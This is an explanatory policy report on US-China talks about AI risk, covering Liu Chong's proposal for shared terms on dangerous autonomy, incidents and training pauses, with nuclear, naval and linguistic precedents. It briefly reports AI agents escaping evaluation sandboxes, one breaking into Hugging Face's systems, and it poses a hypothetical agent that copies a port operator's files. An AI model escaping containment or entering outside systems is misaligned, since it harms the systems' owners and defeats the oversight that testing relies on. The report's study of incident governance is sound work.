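# A shared US-China vocabulary for AI risk: dangerous autonomy, security incidents and training pauses

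## What has been proposed, and what have the two governments agreed?

The US and Chinese governments have held talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2024. In September 2026 they agreed to continue the talks as a formal dialogue and to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but they did not say publicly which incidents they meant. On 28 September, four days after the two presidents met in Washington, the Chinese scholar Liu Chong proposed in an article that the two countries first agree on a common vocabulary for AI risk. He wanted them to settle how much independent action makes an AI system dangerously autonomous, which model behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training because the risk has grown.

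The talks mainly concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, images and computer code, using a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve that output. Later in training, the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the parameters to make successful behavior more likely. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to work through a task over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for the next question after each answer, an agent can go on to run code or log in to another computer.

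Developers and government institutes run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. They test hazardous skills such as hacking in a sandbox, a closed environment that cuts the model off from outside systems so that its mistakes do no harm. The isolation sometimes fails. In July 2026 an agent from OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, left its evaluation environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident started that year's argument over safety, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). In August Kimi K3, a Chinese model developed by Moonshot AI, got round a sandbox of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

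### Liu Chong's proposal

Liu directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing research institute with ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Choi, the Beijing correspondent of the South Korean news agency Newspim, summarised Liu's article from a report in the *South China Morning Post*. This account of Liu's argument relies on press reports, so some of his exact wording may have been lost.

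An article by a CICIR scholar is not a government position, but the institute is close to officials with a stake in any agreement. The ministry itself is wary of American AI. Two weeks before Liu's article, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that leading American models might seriously endanger the computer networks China most depends on. He cited Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples, The Straits Times reported.

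Liu argues that AI capabilities change too quickly for any single threshold to permanently separate safe AI from unsafe AI. He would therefore replace abstract red lines with a system that ties changes in risk to levels of response. As a hypothetical example, a red line might forbid any model from copying itself to outside computers. A graded scheme would instead set out what a developer does as tests show a model getting closer to that ability, starting with more frequent testing, then tighter isolation, and at a higher level a halt to training. Such a scheme still needs a threshold for every step, but Liu does not expect a threshold to stay in the right place once it is set.

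The graded scheme only works between two countries if both can tell which level they are on, so they need common terms. Liu wants terms and criteria that governments, companies and researchers can all understand. He puts this ahead of any comprehensive rules because he expects the risks of "superintelligence" to change faster than negotiators could write rules. Under his proposal, trust would then grow step by step.

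Liu is equally definite that neither country would have to hand over core technology or model parameters, or adopt the other's industrial policy. Excluding parameters matters because anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. According to Choi, Liu wants to separate risk management from the technological contest so that a minimum of cooperation survives even if the contest gets worse.

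Some of Liu's other proposals in the article would require more of one side than the other. He wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing information about AI risk because many of the most advanced American models are closed, so outsiders can use them but cannot inspect their parameters. He also wants closer supervision of frontier developers, so that a handful of companies do not decide the direction of AI governance, and he wants to make mature safety techniques a public good that other countries can use.

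There is a case for asking the Americans to go first, because they have the more capable models. Even Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that American developers were debating, The Korea Times noted. But the Kimi K3 episode suggests that Chinese developers already have something to disclose. A company that releases an open model by publishing its parameters lets outsiders examine the finished model, but may still not disclose what happened during training and testing, which is the information an incident channel would need. Washington could fairly ask for the same disclosures in return, and the press accounts do not report that Liu offered them.

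Others had started this debate before Liu joined it. Ahead of the Washington summit, Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, wrote in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* that the two countries could notify each other of major AI incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together. Li accepted the phrase "red lines", but applied it to the rivalry between the two states rather than to a model's abilities. In the same month, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, both participants in a long-running unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, published proposals on military uses of AI. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the two countries could use the same words to justify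 different degrees of machine autonomy.

*防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (Zheng, 2026) describes a plan by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress and his colleagues for a hotline on urgent AI safety problems and a working group of officials, companies and research institutions. The group would compare testing methods and share research on controlling models when the safety benefit clearly outweighed the risk of spreading capabilities. Liu's list covers more of developers' own work than a hotline would, because it includes the point at which training should slow.

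### The official talks, from Geneva to Beijing

The official record predates these proposals and contains much less. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, a Chinese state television report republished by Chen (2026), traces it to the 2023 San Francisco summit, after which the two governments agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. At the first meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, officials discussed AI's risks and its global governance.

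In Lima that November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) calls this the first substantive joint statement by the two leaders on AI and national security. Agreement was not assured, even on a principle that may seem obvious. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, and Asialink describes Chinese officials as inherently sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk. The two presidents also agreed in Lima to develop military uses of AI prudently and responsibly, according to the television report in Chen. Both commitments concern armed forces, and neither addresses a commercial model that escapes from a test.

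President Donald Trump discussed the subject with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit reported an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Chinese officials have used ever since to frame their dealings with Washington. The Wire China reported that both leaders' teams showed interest in AI "guardrails" and agreed to hold further government-level dialogue. Chinese state television also reported an agreement to hold intergovernmental talks on AI. American media named three topics for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. The Wire China cautioned, however, that no official had confirmed the list.

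China had its own reasons to talk. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* argued that Beijing feared American companies would build powerful cyber tools and withhold them from China while Chinese telecommunications and logistics remained exposed to attack. That fear gives Beijing a motive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication. The contributor also thought Beijing saw AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, and so expected it to regulate them while speeding up their deployment.

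### The September agreement

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident channel through which the US and Chinese governments would notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to qualify as national security events. Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer were meeting the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent presented the channel as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Greer said the talks did not cover American export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

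The Chinese side was noncommittal that day. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. The state news agency Xinhua listed AI-related issues alongside trade and investment but did not mention Bessent's proposal.

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September, and the White House published a fact sheet on the results late the following evening. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it included a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Berkowitz added that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other.

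Chinese state television also reported a dialogue on risks and benefits, a session in November, and a channel for incidents, so both sides have confirmed these points. Other points come from only one government or one official. The White House said that the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke on 28 September of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". Guo also wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. On the American side, Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* attributed a list of possible topics to Bessent: autonomous agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Bessent also suggested the threshold of a "national security event", which appears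 in neither the fact sheet as Berkowitz reported it nor the Chinese television account.

It is also unclear whether the channel is operating yet. Kevin Rudd, whom Chen's report identifies as the global head of the Asia Society, a US think tank, said in early October that he understood it was already running. Five weeks later, Bessent still spoke of an agreement to establish it. Rudd's account was secondhand, so the safer reading is that the governments have agreed on a channel but have not yet shown it in use.

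Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of September might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He argued that cooperation is hard because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still saw some value in talks that help each government understand the risks.

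### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue. He said its purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and he repeated that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported his warning against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

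The plan to compare testing practices comes closest to what Liu had asked for. Two institutes comparing their tests for dangerous autonomy would have to establish whether they are measuring the same thing, which would require some work on definitions even if diplomats never discussed them. But the plan is an American expectation, and Bessent did not name the institutes or the tests.

He made no promise to limit the technology itself, as World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* pointed out. Trump had recently told CBS that he was "not against" guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States second to China. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, argued for cooperation in general terms, saying that it might not solve every challenge but that none would go away without it.

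Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, so chip restrictions, which Greer had kept out of the September talks, were part of the background to the meeting. Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI always under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

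Trump's position is less clear. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. This is weak evidence of an agreement, because the report is a brief summary on a financial news site and does not describe the guardrails. The White House had also not yet issued its own account of the meeting when Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that Trump said in his APEC speech that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. The two positions are compatible if Trump accepts a few bilateral arrangements with Beijing but rejects rules from an international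 body. In that case he and Guo, who prefers the United Nations, want different things from the same dialogue.

After his return, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) attributes the claim to Bessent. Xinhua reported that Xi spoke to Trump about human control of AI in general.

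Press reports up to 21 November do not show whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but he may have meant only an exchange between the presidents rather than a working session between officials. No date or list of participants for a working session had emerged, and neither had any agreed definition of dangerous autonomy, a security incident or the point at which training should pause. According to Veja, the details of the incident channel were still to come on the day of the summit.

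The two presidents expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade is the clearest item on the agenda, since AsiaOne expected the leaders to discuss the final shape of their tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. According to China, they also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Neither government has publicly said whether the plan will cover AI.

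## Why would shared definitions matter?

Suppose the American and Chinese governments have promised to tell each other about "serious AI incidents". A company in Shenzhen is testing an AI agent when it leaves its sandbox and copies files from an American port operator's computers. The company's engineers notice within the hour, shut the agent down and find no damage. If Chinese rules treat an event as an incident only when it causes harm, the engineers would not have to report this one to their ministry, and the ministry would not have to tell Washington.

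A few days later, American investigators find the intrusion and trace it to an address in China. American agencies have previously accused Chinese state hackers of breaking into infrastructure, so the investigators, who don't know about the test, assume the files were copied for espionage or to prepare an attack. Beijing explains what happened once Washington complains, but by then the explanation looks like an excuse.

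The two governments then argue about whether China kept its promise. American officials accuse China of hiding a serious incident. Chinese officials reply that nobody was harmed, so nothing serious happened, and by their definition of "serious" they kept the promise. Each government concludes that the other negotiates in bad faith, and both have less reason to use the channel next time.

A common definition could have stopped this at the start. If the two governments had agreed that any unauthorised entry into an outside system counts as an incident, with or without damage, the company would have known to report it and Beijing could have called first. Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, point out in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures to fall back on in such a case.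 In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren put shared definitions first among the four tasks of a standing dialogue, ahead of exchanging information, notifying each other of incidents and reviewing them afterwards. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, also wanted a common understanding of the risks before anyone negotiated specific outcomes.

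This argument assumes that governments stayed silent because of the wording. Officials who want to hide an accident can do so even if the term for it is clearly defined. Governments have tried agreed terms for nuclear accidents, encounters at sea and cyberattacks, and the mixed results can help test the assumption.

### Nuclear accidents

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Article 2 required each country to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. Article 3 covered unidentified objects detected by missile warning systems, and Article 4 covered planned missile launches that would leave the launching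 country's territory in the direction of the other country.

The negotiators of the 1971 agreement described situations in which silence would be dangerous, without listing definitions, and left the judgement to the country that had the accident. In October 1986, when fire broke out on a Soviet missile submarine near Bermuda, Moscow told Washington within about a day that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. The agreement was meant to produce this behaviour, but it is hard to say how much it contributed, because Mikhail Gorbachev was also about to meet President Ronald Reagan in Reykjavik and had just been through the Chernobyl disaster.

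The 1971 agreement's clearer legacy is a narrower rule that the United States and the Soviet Union adopted on 31 May 1988. In the 1988 agreement, whose text Russian Life (2009) reproduced, they reaffirmed their 1971 obligations and named misinterpretation, miscalculation and accident as possible causes of nuclear war. They also promised at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine. An official applying this rule no longer had to judge whether an event "could create a risk" of war. Reporting could become routine because a launch is easy to recognise.

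The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radioactivity. The explosion was clearly an accident, but the Soviet government was unwilling to say so, and no treaty required it to. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. The state concerned must then notify the countries at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and give the time, place and nature of the accident.

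The convention sets no numerical threshold for "radiological safety significance", which leaves governments room not to report an accident. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material, and scientists later traced its probable source to the southern Urals. No state notified anyone, and Russia denied that its Mayak plant had released the material. The cloud was too thin to endanger people in Europe, so a lawyer could argue that the convention did not apply. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government considers an event too small to report or is hiding it.

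The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency introduced a common measure of severity in 1990, the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES). Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The scale rates events by their effect on people and the environment, the state of the barriers inside the plant, and how many safeguards failed even if nothing escaped.

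Even with INES, the internationally agreed scale for nuclear events, Japanese regulators took a month to settle on a rating for the Fukushima accident of 11 March 2011. They first rated it at level 4, then raised it to 5 a week later and to 7, the maximum, on 12 April. INES helps governments explain an event to the public, and it was never meant to determine when they should contact each other. Liu Chong's graded response levels would face the same delay if a government had to decide on the level before warning anyone.

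### Rules for ships and aircraft

American and Soviet forces harassed each other at sea for much of the 1960s. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber making close passes of the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). The United States had proposed talks that March, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement on 25 May 1972.

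Its opening article defined only three terms: ship, aircraft and formation. Most of the rest lists what a captain or pilot must do or avoid. Ships could not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges, and ships on surveillance had to keep a safe distance. Each side agreed to give notice of anything dangerous to navigation or flight, as a rule three to five days ahead, to pass information on incidents through its naval attachés, and to attend a yearly review.

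Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed stand-off distance, Pedrozo notes, but the American delegation refused. The agreement therefore requires ships operating close together to remain "well clear" of each other, without specifying a distance. A dispute over the exact distance might have ended the talks. The loose phrase let both sides sign, and they could argue at the yearly reviews about what it meant in a particular case.

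According to figures cited by Pedrozo, incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. During the 1973 Yom Kippur War, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) describes how the first yearly review led to a protocol on merchant ships. Relations between the two governments also improved in the early 1970s for other reasons, so the agreement was not the only cause of the decline. But in 1985, after several years of bad relations, Navy Secretary John Lehman still said the number of incidents was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

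The rules did not end the misconduct. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) reports that the United States counted six Soviet violations in eight days in April 1980, and that the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. But the Americans could complain about specific breaches, and this sometimes had an effect. A U.S. Naval Institute article quotes an American diplomat who heard a Soviet admiral admit that a pilot had broken the rules and promise to punish him. Both navies kept the reviews away from the press. They still held one in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019), when relations between Washington and Moscow were poor again.

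The agreement covered only the high seas, and according to a review, published by Air University, of a history of the agreement, the rules were unclear in disputed waters. In February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately rammed two American warships off Crimea. The Americans claimed "innocent passage", the right of foreign ships to cross a country's coastal waters peacefully. The Soviet Union accepted that the right existed but thought foreign warships needed permission to use it. In September 1989 the two governments published a common interpretation that all ships, including warships, had the right without needing to give notice or get permission.

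A shared definition settled that dispute, but only after the Soviet Union had changed its position. The Soviet Union also had a large navy that wanted to sail near other countries' coasts. The text recorded an agreement that the two countries' interests had already made possible.

China and the United States have borrowed much of the 1972 agreement. In 1998 they began annual talks on maritime safety, and the Americans kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because of its Cold War associations. In November 2014 their defence ministers signed rules of behaviour for air and sea encounters. One annex defined terms and another set out conduct between ships, including the 1972 ban on aiming weapons in mock attacks. They added a third annex, on encounters between aircraft, ten months later.

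Confrontations still continued. The U.S. Naval Institute article attributes them partly to the lack of a common definition of international waters. The dispute concerns the exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from a coast where the coastal state controls fishing and other resources. China regards American military surveillance flights and voyages there as hostile acts that violate the duty to use the sea for "peaceful purposes", while the United States considers them lawful. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* lists several more phrases that the two countries interpret differently, such as "due regard" and "marine scientific research", and suggests discussing them at the yearly talks.

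That might clarify the dispute but would not end it, because neither side misunderstands the other. Beijing wants American surveillance to stop, and Washington intends to continue it. The Naval Institute article also cites the American admiral Samuel Paparo, who believed that Chinese crews had orders to make encounters tense so that American forces would leave. If he was right, the crews understood the rules. Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain who opposed a new agreement, noted in 2012 that Chinese pilots had become more professional since a fatal collision in 2001. The 2014 rules therefore did not cause that improvement, and there is little sign that they added much to it.

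### Agreed glossaries

Some governments and experts have worked on definitions without attaching rules to them. A committee of American and Chinese scientists compiled a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms, and the US National Academies credit this work with leading to an official glossary. The official glossary was a project of the P5, the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain). They wanted to make their nuclear consultations more efficient, according to a joint statement reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). In another joint statement, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the five described the glossary working group as being "under China's leadership".

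The P5 states agreed on the idea of a shared nuclear glossary in 2009, published a first edition in 2015 and finished a second in 2021. The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) gives each entry in English, Chinese, French and Russian. For instance, to "de-target" is to keep missile systems from being aimed at any state's territory in peacetime. The foreword refers to 60 "new terms" in English but 60 entries in total in Chinese. Both can be true if every entry in the second edition is new.

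The choice of terms is more revealing, because the section on strategic policy, where the five powers disagree most, has only three entries on about two pages. The section on IAEA safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries divert nuclear material to weapons, runs to about fourteen pages. According to the foreword, the glossary has no legal status, does not change the meaning of any treaty and commits no country to any position. The P5 (2021) then submitted the glossary to the treaty's next review conference as a working paper.

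Hoell and Persbo's *Overcoming disunity* (2020) assesses the five powers' glossary using interviews with more than 60 officials and experts. Critics complained that the first edition borrowed many definitions from existing glossaries and left out words about disarmament, and some called the project a distraction from disarmament. Officials from the five powers replied that the idea came from US-Soviet treaty negotiations, where the two sides had interpreted the same term differently. They thought adopting an existing definition was useful because it confirmed the earlier work.

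Negotiators who settle a technical term early save time later, but agreeing on definitions may not change what states do. BASIC (2018), a British think tank on nuclear policy, describes an early meeting of the five nuclear-weapon states at which France, Britain and the United States agreed on a joint response to nuclear weapons accidents, while China and Russia did not feel able to. Nothing is known to have come of the accident plan since, whereas the five states' glossary of nuclear terms, which China took on, went through two editions. The glossary may not have caused the accident plan to stall, but it let the five report progress on a task that required nothing of their armed forces, and no change in nuclear behaviour is known to have followed from it.

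The glossary may have had a more modest use in giving the five states a reason to meet. They held no formal conference in 2017 or 2018, when their relations were at a low point. After the conferences resumed, the glossary group met three times in Beijing in 2019 and once in London in early 2020.

The attempt at a common cyber vocabulary was less official. The EastWest Institute, an American think tank, and Moscow State University brought together experts who published 20 agreed terms in English and Russian in 2011 and another 20 in 2014, among them "cyber attack" and "cyber war". The Russian government preferred the term "information security", which includes what people read and how it affects them, while Americans mostly meant protecting computers and data. The experts defined only cyber terms and did not resolve the wider disagreement.

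The US and Russia agreed on cyber warning measures in June 2013, including a direct phone line, but they negotiated these separately from the glossary. According to American intelligence agencies, Russian hackers then stole and published Democratic Party emails during the 2016 US election. An operation like that falls between the two countries' vocabularies, since it begins with a computer break-in and does its damage through what people read. A better glossary would hardly have prevented it, because the Russian government wanted the result.

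The Incidents at Sea agreement, with its three definitions, did more to change behaviour than dozens of agreed nuclear and cyber terms, because it also set rules. An officer who broke them could expect the other navy to raise the case at the next review, whereas a glossary contains no rules for a government to break.

### Unanswered calls and useful vagueness

In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart the same day, but China declined the call. Its defence ministry said later that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two governments disagreed about the balloon's purpose, but a missing definition did not prevent the call.

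Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline also went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The defence ministries' line went unused during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. Washington and Moscow, by contrast, used their hotline dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. Chinese leaders have tended to withdraw contact when they are displeased, and a shared vocabulary would not change that. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking. Elmgren and Koh propose putting the AI channel in civilian agencies, using it regularly between emergencies and limiting it to technical facts, so that governments would be less tempted to refuse a call as a political signal.

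Insisting on precise terms can also prevent an agreement. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledged" that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait considered Taiwan part of China, without saying whether it agreed. If either side had demanded a clearer verb, there might have been no communiqué. The AI dialogue similarly began without an agreed name for its subject, which Washington calls "super intelligence" and Beijing does not. Pedrozo also feared that China would use negotiations over naval rules to win concessions on surveillance. Either government could try the same with AI by pressing for a definition of dangerous autonomy that covers its rival's products but not its own.

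Talks about terms may also serve as intelligence gathering. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, defended the dialogue as a way to see where Chinese AI is going and where it is vulnerable. She also mentioned exploiting those vulnerabilities. Such remarks give Chinese officials a reason to keep the discussion abstract, because a developer that explains which behaviour it considers dangerous also reveals what its models can do.

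Agreeing on definitions can also take years. The five nuclear powers took six years from agreeing to write a glossary to publishing one, even though it defined concrete things like detonators. By comparison, less than four years passed between the release of ChatGPT and the break-in at Hugging Face. Elmgren and Koh would start building a notification channel now, although both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are still underdeveloped. The 1972 agreement partly supports their view, because the US and Soviet navies began with rough wording and came to understand it better by discussing real cases.

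### Where the comparison with AI fails

The officials who signed the naval agreement commanded the ships it covered, but private companies build and test most frontier models, and a government can report only what it learns from them. Pedrozo described a similar gap at sea. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships, directed by government vessels, tried to snag the towed cable of the American surveillance ship Impeccable, and a navy-to-navy agreement would not have applied to them. Negotiators can close some such gaps with a definition. A US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990) defines "armed forces" to include the Soviet Border Troops and the US Coast Guard. An AI agreement could similarly name the companies it covers, but each government would still need a law requiring those companies to report.

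A nuclear weapon is also in one place at a time. The 1971 agreement could oblige a weapon's owner to render it harmless because the owner could, at least in principle, find it. If thieves copy a model's parameters, or a company publishes them, nobody can be sure of destroying every copy. It may also be unclear which government is responsible for reporting an incident. If an American criminal uses an open Chinese model on rented computers in Singapore to attack a hospital in Germany, three or four governments could each expect another to give the warning. The 1986 convention avoids most of this confusion because the country where a reactor stands has to report.

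AI also has no counterpart to the measurements behind INES. Inspectors can measure how much radioactive material escaped and what dose people received, yet Fukushima still took a month to classify. There is no agreed unit for how far an agent exceeded its instructions, or for the harm it would have done if an engineer had not stopped it. The way INES treats failed safeguards may still carry over to AI. An event at a plant can receive a rating because safeguards failed, even if no radiation escaped. Two governments could similarly judge an AI incident by how many barriers an agent got through, without first agreeing on how dangerous the agent was.

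## Do the same words mean the same thing in English and Chinese?

If the US and China sign a text on AI incidents, they will probably sign it in English and Chinese, with both versions equally valid. Many technical words would be easy to translate. The terms Liu Chong wants the two countries to agree on first are among the harder ones, because the usual Chinese equivalent often has a broader meaning than the English word or a different emphasis.

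The table lists eight of these terms. Some appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework, guidance that China first released in 2024 under its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

| Chinese | Pinyin | Usual English | Official Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 安全 | anquan | safety; security | Cybersecurity Law (网络安全法) |
| 失控 | shikong | loss of control | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) |
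| 可控 | kekong | controllable | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, in the phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" |
| 事件 | shijian | event; incident | Emergency Response Law (突发事件应对法) |
| 事故 | shigu | accident | Emergency Response Law, as one category of emergency |
| 红线 | hongxian | red line | Xi's remarks to Biden in Lima, November 2024 |
| 底线 | dixian | bottom line | Xi's speech to senior officials on major risks, January 2019 |
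| 智能爆发 | zhineng baofa | intelligence explosion; intelligence burst | Framework 2.0 has a related word, yueqian (跃迁), "leap" |

### One word for safety and security

English speakers mostly use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from enemies. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both. In *此安全非彼安全*, Zhao (2026) urged Chinese engineers to separate the two ideas, borrowing a simple test in which a system has a safety problem if it harms its surroundings and a security problem if something in its surroundings can harm it.

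Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to stress national security and crime, but the two names are identical when translated word for word into Chinese. Translators working from Chinese into English have to choose between the two words each time. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing, uses *anquan* for both the "safety" in "safety guardrails" and the "security" in "peace and security", within a few pages of each other.

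Readers can usually tell from the context whether "anquan" means safety or security, but Zhao gives a case where they might not. A developer argues that a self-driving car is safe because there is a countermeasure for every hazard the engineers identified. But an attacker could still bypass the signature check on software updates and change how the car's perception software reacts. If the review documents call both the hazards and this weakness "anquan problems", the reviewers may recheck the list of hazards and never ask about the signature check.

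The July break-in at Hugging Face was a safety failure, because OpenAI's agent harmed someone else's systems, and also a security failure, because Hugging Face had an intruder. The broad Chinese word has an advantage here because a duty to report "anquan incidents" would cover the event from either company's point of view.

Zhao suggests using anbao (安保) for "security" in new papers and textbooks, while leaving the names of existing laws unchanged. Chinese speakers associate anbao with guards and protective arrangements. Zhao concedes that the old usage is fixed in laws, standards and professional qualifications, so the change could take many years. Zhao also suggests putting the English word in brackets after the Chinese one, which diplomats could do at once.

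Brackets would not solve the political problem. Under Xi's "holistic approach to national security", which dates from 2014, political security is the foundation of all other kinds and means above all the Communist Party's hold on power. State security minister Chen Yixin applied this approach to AI in his essay of 13 September 2026. One of the six principal risks he listed was a threat to the security of China's political regime, according to Rao (2026) in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Cowhig (2026) translated the essay in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* and gave an example of such a threat in an introduction: AI can produce persuasive, human-sounding argument so cheaply that someone could use it on an industrial scale against the Party's leadership.

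American definitions of severe AI risk leave this out. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), US experts define a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable, and a government could fall without either happening. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities. The 2023 version also tracked persuasion, which is closer to Chen's concern, but OpenAI dropped that category in 2025.

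The difference would affect Bessent's plan for the two sides to compare how they test models. China's standard for generative AI services lists 31 anquan risks, and the first group is content that violates "core socialist values". A Chinese institute could truthfully report that a model had passed its anquan tests even if many of the test questions were about politics. An American official who read "passed its safety tests" might assume the institute had checked whether the model could help make a pathogen.

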